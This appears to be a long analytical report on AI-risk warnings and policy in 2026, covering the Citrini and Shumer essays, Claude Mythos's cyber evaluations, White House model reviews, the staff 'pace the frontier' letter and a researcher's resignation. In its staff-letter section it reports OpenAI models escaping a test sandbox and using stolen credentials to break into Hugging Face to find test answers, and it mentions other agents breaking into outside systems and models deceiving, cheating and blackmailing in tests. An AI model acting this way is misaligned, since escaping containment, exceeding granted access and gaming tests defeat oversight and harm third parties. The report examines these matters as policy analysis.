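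Citrini Research's memo also gives too little support for one of its spending estimates. In the memo, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%, and white-collar workers do about 75% of that spending. If 2% of them stopped such spending entirely, the direct loss would be only 1.5%. The rest would have to come from job losses among the very best paid, or from workers who kept their jobs but spent less because they were worried. The memo describes both effects but gives no evidence of how large either would be.

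A few weeks later, Chen (2026) turned much the same chain into a mathematical model in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. In the model, labour's share of income falls when firms replace workers with AI, and falls further when weak demand pushes firms to replace more of them. It rises when AI creates new tasks for people. If new tasks appear fast enough, labour's share holds steady or grows. If they appear somewhat too slowly, it declines to a new stable level. If AI improves faster than a critical rate, labour's share collapses.

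Chen assumes that workers spend a larger part of their income than owners of capital do. In Citrini's scenario, labour's share of output falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028. If workers spend 70% of their income and owners spend 30%, that fall would reduce consumption from about 52% of output to 48%. Output would have to grow by about 8% over those four years to keep consumption level. That is a modest rate, and the memo describes the fastest productivity growth since the 1950s. The shift from wages to profits could slow spending, but it would not cause a collapse without a wave of saving or a credit crisis.

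Chen calls the paper a stress test rather than a forecast. It helps readers see what the outcome depends on, but its proof of the critical rate contains a mistake. In the equation as printed, stronger displacement makes the economy more stable, the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

The trading firm Citadel Securities disputed how quickly the memo's crisis would arrive. According to RCM Alternatives' *When Skynet Writes a Substack*, its analyst Frank Flight pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year and that a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis showed stable use of AI at work. He added that AI's ability to improve itself doesn't make companies adopt it faster, because they still have to integrate it and deal with regulators. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) overstated the force of this rebuttal, because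 data from early 2026 can show only that a crisis had not yet begun, which Citrini had also said, and not what would happen in 2027.

### The market on 23 February

On Monday 23 February, the day after the memo appeared, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

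There was plenty of other news. Donald Trump had said over the weekend that he would raise a new global tariff from 10% to 15%. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), the Associated Press report that afternoon, blamed the drop on the tariffs and investors' fear of AI, and did not mention Citrini. Shares in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike fell 9.8% after Anthropic released a tool that looks for security flaws in code. IBM's shares fell 13.1%. *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (Trading Economics, 2026) attributed IBM's fall to Anthropic's new coding tools, but *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (The Irish Times, 2026) listed it among the reactions to the memo.

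Investors had also been selling such shares for weeks. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500 lost 1.6% on 12 February, more than it lost on the day after the memo. Shumer's essay had come out two days earlier, but it can't have started the selling either, because Shumer wrote in it that software companies had already lost $1 trillion in value in a week.

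The best evidence that the memo affected share prices is the 7.2% fall in American Express. Trading Economics linked the drop to research warning of mass unemployment, and Citrini had singled the company out as the card firm that would suffer most. Visa and Mastercard, which the memo also named, fell too. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study, measured abnormal returns (price movements beyond what the wider market would predict) in the days around 24 February. The reaction was uneven, and the sharpest falls were among companies whose revenue was most threatened by faster modernisation of old systems. This pattern fits the news about coding tools better than it fits a general fear of unemployment. The memo probably moved payment shares, but it contributed less to the wider market's fall than the headlines implied.

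Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners already anxious about the economy and the threat of war. Like the play, the memo imitated news, with invented headlines attributed to Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times*. A reader who saw only a screenshot could mistake them for real ones.

The Irish Times noted that Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, is a former paramedic with no credentials as an analyst, and that subscribers pay $999 a year for the newsletter. Selling subscriptions gave him a reason to seek attention, but his earlier career doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

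### Central bankers and legislators

Two days after the memo came out, Christopher Waller, a governor of America's central bank, the Federal Reserve, said that it overstated the effect on jobs and that AI was "a tool" (Curran, 2026, *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*). He also said at the event that he was not "a doom and gloomer" about AI, according to a Reuters account published by Allwork.Space (2026, *Fed's Waller Calls AI "Unsettling" For Workers*).

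The subject was already on the Federal Reserve's agenda before the memo. Another governor, Barr (2026), had devoted a speech to it five days earlier, *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*. In *Labor Market Data*, a speech on 23 February, Waller (2026) said he had talked about AI often lately and would do so again the next day. So the memo gave him something to respond to at an event that was already arranged.

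Lisa Cook, a third governor, warned on the same day that cutting interest rates might not fix unemployment caused by AI. She was worried about an economy in which output and demand stay strong while some workers lose their jobs. Lower rates would then raise prices without bringing those jobs back. Citrini Research had said the same about rates, but for nearly the opposite reason. In its memo, demand collapses and prices could spiral down.

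Chilson and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Something big is happening in AI* that many people feared AI and that this put pressure on legislators to restrict it, but they cited no bill that Shumer had prompted. They recommended a bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act, which would give businesses a tax credit for training staff to use AI. They said Shumer could have mentioned it, so the proposal was presumably older than his essay. Citrini invented two bills, one that would tax the computing used to run AI and one that would give the public a share of AI companies' returns.

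### "Irresponsible, and unproductive"

Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who work with the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the tone and conclusions of Shumer's essay "irresponsible, and unproductive". They argued that an essay that opens with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people, whatever its author intended. They also thought his claim that a few hundred researchers were shaping the future contradicted his account of building whole apps from a few sentences, which anyone could do.

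The complaint about the pandemic is fair. Covid changed daily life in about three weeks, and Shumer himself wrote that AI's effects would take time to spread through the economy. The charge that he contradicted himself is weaker, since a small group can control how a technology develops while millions of people use it. Chilson and Frazier also accused him of telling people to become "preppers rather than creators", although most of his advice was to experiment with AI for an hour a day, build things and learn new tools. He also recommended saving money and being careful about debt, which would be sensible for most households even if he was wrong.

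Shumer answered that people deserved to know and have time to prepare even if the chance of such disruption was only 20%, according to Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*. That is a good reason to publish a warning, because a worker who learns to use AI and saves a little loses very little if the disruption never comes. But the essay he posted was far more certain. It said "we're not making predictions" and told readers that nothing done on a computer was safe in the medium term. Had he included the 20% figure, readers could have decided for themselves how much to change their lives.

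Both statements were overstated, and so was the claim that the code was "usually perfect", for which he offered no data beyond his own projects. The Citrini memo called itself a scenario and admitted that parts of it would not happen, so it is harder to charge with overstatement. Its weakest claim was that the cycle had "no natural brake", since falling prices, new jobs and slow adoption could all slow it.

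### Jobs in 2026 and the forecasts still to come

The American labour market looked calm when the essays appeared. Barr said it had slowed through the summer of 2025 and was stabilising. Curran quoted Cook as saying that unemployment was 4.3% and layoffs were subdued, though unemployment among recent graduates had risen over several years when some employers gave entry-level tasks to AI. Reuters said analysts disagreed about how much AI had contributed to the weaker job market.

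Chen found early signs that wages in occupations exposed to AI were falling behind wages elsewhere, and expected firms to stop hiring before they began to lay people off. The graduates' difficulties are consistent with that prediction, but also with an ordinary slowdown in hiring. The 11% rise in job postings for software engineers is evidence against rapid displacement in the occupation where AI was most advanced.

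None of these figures can show what happened after the more capable models of mid and late 2026 arrived. Citrini's forecasts have dates, so readers can tell which ones are due.

| Event in Citrini's scenario | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings fall below 5.5 million, 15% fewer than a year before | October 2026 | Due |
| The software company ServiceNow reports slower growth and cuts 15% of its staff | October 2026 | Due |
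| The United States is in recession | By the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |
| New unemployment claims reach 487,000 | Third quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Unemployment reaches 10.2% | June 2028 | Not yet due |

The government's survey of job openings and ServiceNow's third-quarter results will test the first two predictions. Even if both come true, they would be weak support for the rest of the scenario, because tariffs or high interest rates could also reduce hiring. A low unemployment rate at the end of 2026 would not refute the scenario, in which unemployment doesn't jump until 2027. The recession is the first predicted event that would clearly distinguish Citrini's forecast from its critics'.

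Shumer's claims about programming have proved more accurate than his critics expected, now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. He also said that AI capable of massive disruption could exist by the end of 2026, and in programming it arguably already does. His forecast of one to five years for other professions covers February 2027 to February 2031. Neither that forecast nor Kahn's prediction that they will take much longer has been tested yet.

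## Warnings issued by AI companies and their staff, January to August 2026

In 2026 many of the most prominent warnings about AI came from the people building it. Between January and August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published two long essays on AI's risks, the company held back its most capable model, and more than 1,200 employees of competing laboratories signed a joint letter to Washington. During the same months the Trump administration, which had promised not to hinder the industry, began reviewing frontier models before their release. Sceptics suspected the companies of using the warnings to advertise their products or to seek rules that would keep competitors out.

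### Amodei on the mistakes of 2023 and 2024

Amodei posted "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei asked readers to imagine that 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared in one country around 2027 and worked much faster than anyone else. A national security adviser would want to know whether they were hostile, whether a terrorist or dictator could use them, and what would happen to everyone else's jobs. Amodei thought AI might be equivalent to such a country within one or two years, but said it could take considerably longer.

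He took seriously the possibility that AI could turn against people, because models had already shown deception, cheating and blackmail in tests. But he rejected the argument that training will inevitably make a capable AI seek power, which he thought mistook a vague idea about incentives for proof. He expected any dangerous behaviour to be stranger and harder to predict than this argument implied.

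Amodei also criticized earlier warnings. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. Their language reminded him of religion or science fiction, and they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this had made a backlash inevitable and turned AI risk into a partisan issue. As a result, in his view, politicians by 2026 were thinking mainly about AI's opportunities, although the danger was much closer.

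Amodei offered this as an impression and named nobody. He had signed the 2023 extinction statement, so he presumably did not object to every stark warning of that period. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi thought the essay good in many respects but disputed its account of the backlash. The fights over SB 1047 and Biden's order support Amodei's account better for Democrats than for Republicans.

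His policy requests were modest. He wanted tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He wrote that governments should impose stronger rules only if stronger evidence of danger appeared.

The essay drew attention, partly because Amodei had given Axios an advance copy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning to the world, and a commentary in Lawfare advised policymakers to treat his views with some scepticism because of his financial stake. But the White House did not change course in the following two months. Amodei was also poorly placed to persuade this administration, which designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. As late as the end of April, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth called him "an ideological lunatic". Illinois did pass a transparency law early in the year, but Anthropic had supported the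 bill directly, so its passage is not evidence that the essay persuaded anyone.

### Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public. Instead, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a few large technology companies got access first through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Anthropic backed the project with up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

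Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. It warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Unlike most alarm texts, its warning was about an existing product that outsiders could test.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The institute also ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged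 16.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once given network access, and that its ability to attack well-defended ones was unknown. The finding was narrower than some headlines suggested, but it confirmed that the model was a real advance.

### The White House turns to reviewing models

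Governments reacted within weeks. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Around the end of April, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Officials were worried about misuse and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and additional customers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no legal authority to block the model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result an "informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

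In early May, some officials were pushing for a system that would give the government first access to new models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Trump was expected to sign an executive order later that month but postponed it over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

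The delay gave time for a compromise. The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners, while some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The order that Trump signed on 2 June set the limit at 30 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the texts.

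The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how the review should work. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can then volunteer to share a covered model with the government and work with officials to choose which partners get early access. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

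The order's contents suggest that Mythos was its main cause. It defines dangerous models by their ability to hack, and its trusted partners resemble the companies in Project Glasswing. It does not cover biological weapons, lost jobs or AI with goals of its own, all of which Amodei had stressed in January. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) also attributed the policy change to more powerful models, and mentioned the April announcement in particular.

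The effect of Mythos's abilities is hard to separate from the effect of what Anthropic wrote about them. NSA staff were testing the model themselves and were reportedly impressed, so officials did not have to rely on the company's claims. OpenAI also had a model with strong hacking skills by May, so the government would probably have had to address the issue soon even if Anthropic had said nothing. But Opus 4.6, a notable advance in February, had not prompted a federal review, and Anthropic's public refusal to sell Mythos gave officials a reason to look at this model immediately. The government probably acted because of the model's abilities, though the announcement helps explain why it did so in the spring.

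### Epoch AI checks the claims

By late May, many security specialists thought the reaction to Mythos had been excessive, since no wave of AI-driven attacks had followed. The absence of attacks was weak evidence against the warning, because Anthropic had restricted the model to prevent them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours who had made an early video about Mythos, answered critics in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at "50/50".

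The most thorough public check, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, appeared on 11 June. It separated two skills that Anthropic had claimed together, both of which an attacker needs. One is finding a vulnerability, and the other is writing an exploit, a method of using a known vulnerability to break into a system or crash it.

Anthropic's claim of a leap in writing exploits was well supported. Epoch combined about 15 exploit tests into one index and plotted models' scores against their release dates. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found the two models roughly equal, but Epoch traced this partly to tests of a weaker, early version of Mythos and partly to tests so easy that both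 models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on Mythos's ability to find flaws was mixed. At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may not be due to Mythos alone, because the organisations were also searching much harder, with Anthropic paying for some of the work. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE said that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had presented, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

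The maintainers of curl, a widely used piece of software, had already checked it with several AI tools before Mythos examined it. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos on par with elite security researchers. Epoch concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that its advantage over earlier models lay mostly in judging which ones were real and serious.

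Anthropic's announcement was therefore not just hype, although there was less public evidence of a leap in finding vulnerabilities than in exploiting them. The case for restricting such models had also weakened by late June. Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that models anyone can download were catching up, so defenders could not rely on companies to keep these skills from criminals.

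### From disclosure to binding tests

In June Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself", a post with internal data on the possibility of recursive self-improvement. The company reported that Claude was writing the large majority of new code in Anthropic's codebase. It argued that if AI kept speeding up AI research, the world had no tools for deliberately controlling the pace. The share of code that AI writes is only indirect evidence of faster research, for the same reasons that limit its use in judging "AI 2027". Still, the company was reporting first-hand on its own laboratory, and outsiders had little other information about it.

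Amodei's second essay of the year, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, drew policy conclusions from both Mythos and the post. He wrote that Anthropic had backed disclosure laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and rules written too early might have made companies spend their effort on the wrong dangers. He now thought the risks were "clearly here" and wanted the government to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

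His proposal applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power:

- A qualified outside body would test each model for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.
- The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism.
- Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

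This was a large change from January, when he had asked only for limited rules. It was consistent with what he had said then, that stronger evidence would justify stronger measures. But the new evidence was mostly about hacking. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might come later, so "clearly here" was fair for the first of his four dangers but overstated the others.

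Washington then treated Anthropic more harshly than his proposal would have, with fewer protections for the company. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and a related model for general use, Fable 5, on 9 June. In mid-June the Commerce Department sent it an export-control directive that forced it to take both offline, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai recounts in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Access did not return for several weeks. At the end of June OpenAI had to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one.

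These interventions are poor evidence that the June texts persuaded anyone. Officials acted against particular models with strong hacking capabilities, and used existing export powers instead of the independent tests Amodei had proposed. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the pattern a "shadow AI policy" because the administration shaped the industry case by case without writing down its rules. Five Democratic senators later asked the White House to explain how it assessed models and what justified the restrictions on Anthropic.

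### The staff letter of 28 July

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, the new GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system, had escaped from a closed test environment. They found an unknown vulnerability that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

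The following week, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

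Unlike the pause letter, this was a request to create a way to slow or halt AI development, but not to use it yet.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Staff letter, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act first | All AI laboratories | The US government |
| Main request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Help to develop ways of pacing automated AI research |
| Timing | Immediately, for at least six months | No date for using the tools |
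| If companies do not cooperate | Governments impose a moratorium | Not covered |

"Pace" is also a broader term than "pause". Governments could pace development by slowing it a little for a month or a great deal for years. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signatories and said that they "don't want a pause" but want the option to slow down later, with a third party's support (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

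The letter's wording attracted unusually senior signatories. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Notebookcheck also lists Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as a signatory, and names two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as the organisers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies soon after it came out.

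Support among staff below the leadership varied by company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) compared an early count of signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those counted for Google and DeepMind. The staff numbers are rough and include many people who don't work on frontier models. Even so, Anthropic employees supplied nearly half the signatures, and they may have found it easier to sign because their chief executive supported the letter.

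Signatories also disagreed about what might come next, as they had over the 2023 letter. Micah Carroll of OpenAI and a colleague who posts as viemccoy could both support preparing the tools. But Carroll wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter still understated the danger. He objected to its opening promise of "a dramatically better future" and said that "address emerging risks" could mean anything from a hacked company to the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many important signatures. The drawback is that a government could claim to have met the request by funding a little research on verification.

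The staff letter's phrase "pace the frontier" spread quickly. On 4 September, the legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws used it in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated initiatives to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, called on the companies to work together, and described recent misbehaviour by AI models as a "warning shot". "We Must Pace the Frontier" also took its title from the phrase that September.

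### The voluntary review in August

On 3 August, six days after the letter appeared, the White House announced that its voluntary framework for reviewing models was complete. The next day officials discussed it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Trump's June order had set a deadline of about 1 August, so officials would have had to finish the framework by then even without the letter.

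The order required them to finish, though the summer's hacking incidents may have affected the details. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) cited several cases of models seemingly going rogue as context for the meeting. Anthropic had also confirmed that its agents broke into outside systems during tests. It is impossible to tell what difference these incidents made without seeing the drafts, and the administration has kept even the final framework private.

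Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the talks as saying that the review covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Open models are exempt. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and the threshold for hacking ability is classified. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

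It is also unclear how voluntary the review is. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company could not really refuse once the White House decided its model was a security risk. The treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June supports her view.

The August review does little of what the staff letter requested. It is a national scheme that concerns release and contains no known method for slowing research. The letter's signatories worried about AI speeding up research inside a laboratory, which can happen long before a company plans to release anything. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review triggered by a planned release could have missed it. At the end of September the administration and six companies agreed on independent audits and internal controls, but Duball's *White House,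 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* still described the approach as self-regulation.

### Testing the charge of marketing

Quartz wrote that Amodei delivered his January warning "from a podium built out of venture capital". Critics who also suspect a commercial motive say that a company calling its model too dangerous to sell is telling customers and investors how capable the model is. They also say that a company asking for regulation may want rules its competitors cannot afford, as Andreessen had argued in 2023.

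The first accusation has some support. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that by mid-May major companies and governments around the world were clamouring for access to Mythos and similar models. Anthropic's valuation was also climbing steeply. The company's rapid growth could explain much of that, but a reputation for having the most powerful model probably helped.

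Anthropic also gave up sales by holding back Mythos, which it could have sold widely in April. Sceptics can reply that it gave up less than it seemed to. If the White House was right about the shortage of computing power, Anthropic could not have served every customer anyway. The restriction was also short, because Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on general sale two months later with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The government's suspension of Fable 5 was a clearer loss. Anthropic did not choose it, but a company that tells officials its models are dangerous risks having them restricted.

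The wish to sell Mythos may help explain how loudly Anthropic announced its results, but it cannot explain the results. If the company had invented the danger, independent tests should have found an ordinary model. The British institute and Epoch instead found a large advance, although Epoch could not confirm every part of the claim.

Anthropic's lobbying on regulation fits its warnings fairly well. It backed the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, which impose duties on large developers like itself. It opposes a federal law that would override state rules unless the replacement is at least as strong. In June Amodei promised substantial financial backing for a bill that would let the government block Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also publicly praised the voluntary order, and could have settled for that if it only wanted to look responsible.

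Some of Anthropic's proposals would help it commercially. Tighter controls on chips would slow its Chinese rivals. Compulsory outside tests would be harder for a new competitor than for Anthropic. Mandatory approval would probably be hardest on makers of open models, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia made a related argument that early restrictions would leave the market to a few companies with closed models.

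The policy that emerged did not give Anthropic this protection. The August review covers closed models such as Claude and exempts the open models that compete with it. The American companies that lost out were those the White House had not briefed. Semafor reported fears that they would stay out of the scheme because they knew too little about it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" that could prove more burdensome than Biden's policy. Large laboratories do gain from knowing rules that smaller ones have never seen, but they have that advantage because the administration kept the rules secret, and Anthropic's proposal had called for protection against arbitrary decisions.

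OpenAI's record is less consistent. At the time of the June order, it asked for mandatory tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to The Decoder. It also wants federal rules to replace state laws, and it opposed California's stricter bill in 2024. Both positions could reflect a sincere preference for one national standard, which would also be cheaper to follow. Google preferred voluntary audits by a body that the industry supports and the government supervises. The three companies probably would not have asked for such different rules if their warnings were a joint plan to shut out competitors.

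Amodei rejected the view that AI needed "better marketing", and argued in his June essay that the public was worried because the risks were real and that telling people about them was part of his duty. His willingness to accept binding tests makes this easier to believe, although it doesn't make his forecasts more accurate. The staff letter is weaker evidence of sincerity. It asked no company to slow down, so signing it required almost no sacrifice from the laboratories, and many of their leaders were already saying similar things in public. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had discussed the "need" to slow AI development the day after the letter appeared. A better test of sincerity would be whether a company accepts outside limits on its research when those limits delay a product.

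## The September 2026 resignation thread and the call to slow down

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), although X counts views rather than individual people. Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, his main rivals had agreed, and President Trump had dismissed the fears behind the call.

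| Date in September | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Coxon posts his thread |
| 9 | Anthropic researchers publicly agree with him; a Republican calls for a special session of Congress; Senator Bernie Sanders promises a bill to pause advanced AI |
| 12 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier"; Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorse it |
| 13 | Trump says that people are raising fears about things that "won't happen" |
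| 18 | Anthropic announces that Accenture will evaluate it from the inside; chatbot subscribers sue four AI companies |
| 29 | Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House |

### What Coxon claimed

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources. He said the people building them sincerely believed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press privately admitted they were afraid.

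Coxon also tried to explain why such people carried on. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but they expected everyone else to act irresponsibly and concluded that they had to get there first. He thought that no private company should start such a gamble on its own, and that rushing alignment work required extraordinary confidence that there was no better course.

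His remedies were milder than the headlines suggested. He was optimistic about coordination and thought July's attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American laboratories to agree on a pace. He thought a global race would be harder to prevent and might require something costly, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He urged other researchers to use the moment to call for different conditions, but did not endorse any bill.

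Coxon's only evidence was his own testimony. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that he had spent three years at the two companies, but only four months at Anthropic. Colleagues still at Anthropic backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years.

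These replies confirm that some senior researchers fear extinction and keep working anyway, but they don't show how many of "the people building AI" agree. Hubinger also put the chance of extinction this decade at more than 10%. That is one expert's judgement, and other well-informed people would give very different numbers.

Three weeks later, the charge that neither company was acting responsibly gained some support in OpenAI's case. On 29 September, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

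Two of Coxon's statements were overstated. He wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous, but did not compare AI with nuclear weapons or anything else. He also wrote that AI would soon be able to hack anything, which nobody had shown in September. In the spring, Britain's AI Security Institute could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network. The hacking forecast looks less far-fetched now. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography in early December, after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Weak cryptography would still be only one of many ways into a system.

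### Why this resignation spread further

Researchers had left AI companies over safety before, but far fewer people had noticed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of Coxon's thread by 13 September, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, which implies about 6 million for Leike. Leike co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence until he left in May 2024, so rank does not explain Coxon's larger audience.

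Timing probably explains much of the difference. In 2024 readers had to imagine what a departing safety researcher feared, but by September 2026 models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had left test environments and got into real computer systems. The July staff letter had also made it normal for people at the laboratories to voice their worries in public.

The replies from Coxon's colleagues must have helped, since journalists could report that Anthropic's own alignment scientists sided with him. According to Solender, Coxon had also given up his Anthropic shares when the company was preparing to go public. And the thread was short enough to read in two minutes, unlike Amodei's January essay or "Situational Awareness".

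Nobody can measure how much each of these contributed. But the posts passed 100 million views overnight, before Amodei's essay and before most politicians had commented. Official attention therefore can't explain the early audience, though it may explain the later growth.

### Amodei's three steps

According to paddo, Amodei soon commented that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On Saturday 12 September he published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons he had become convinced of this in the previous few months.

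The first was recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thought had made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he argued that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

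He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The evaluators check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
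- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

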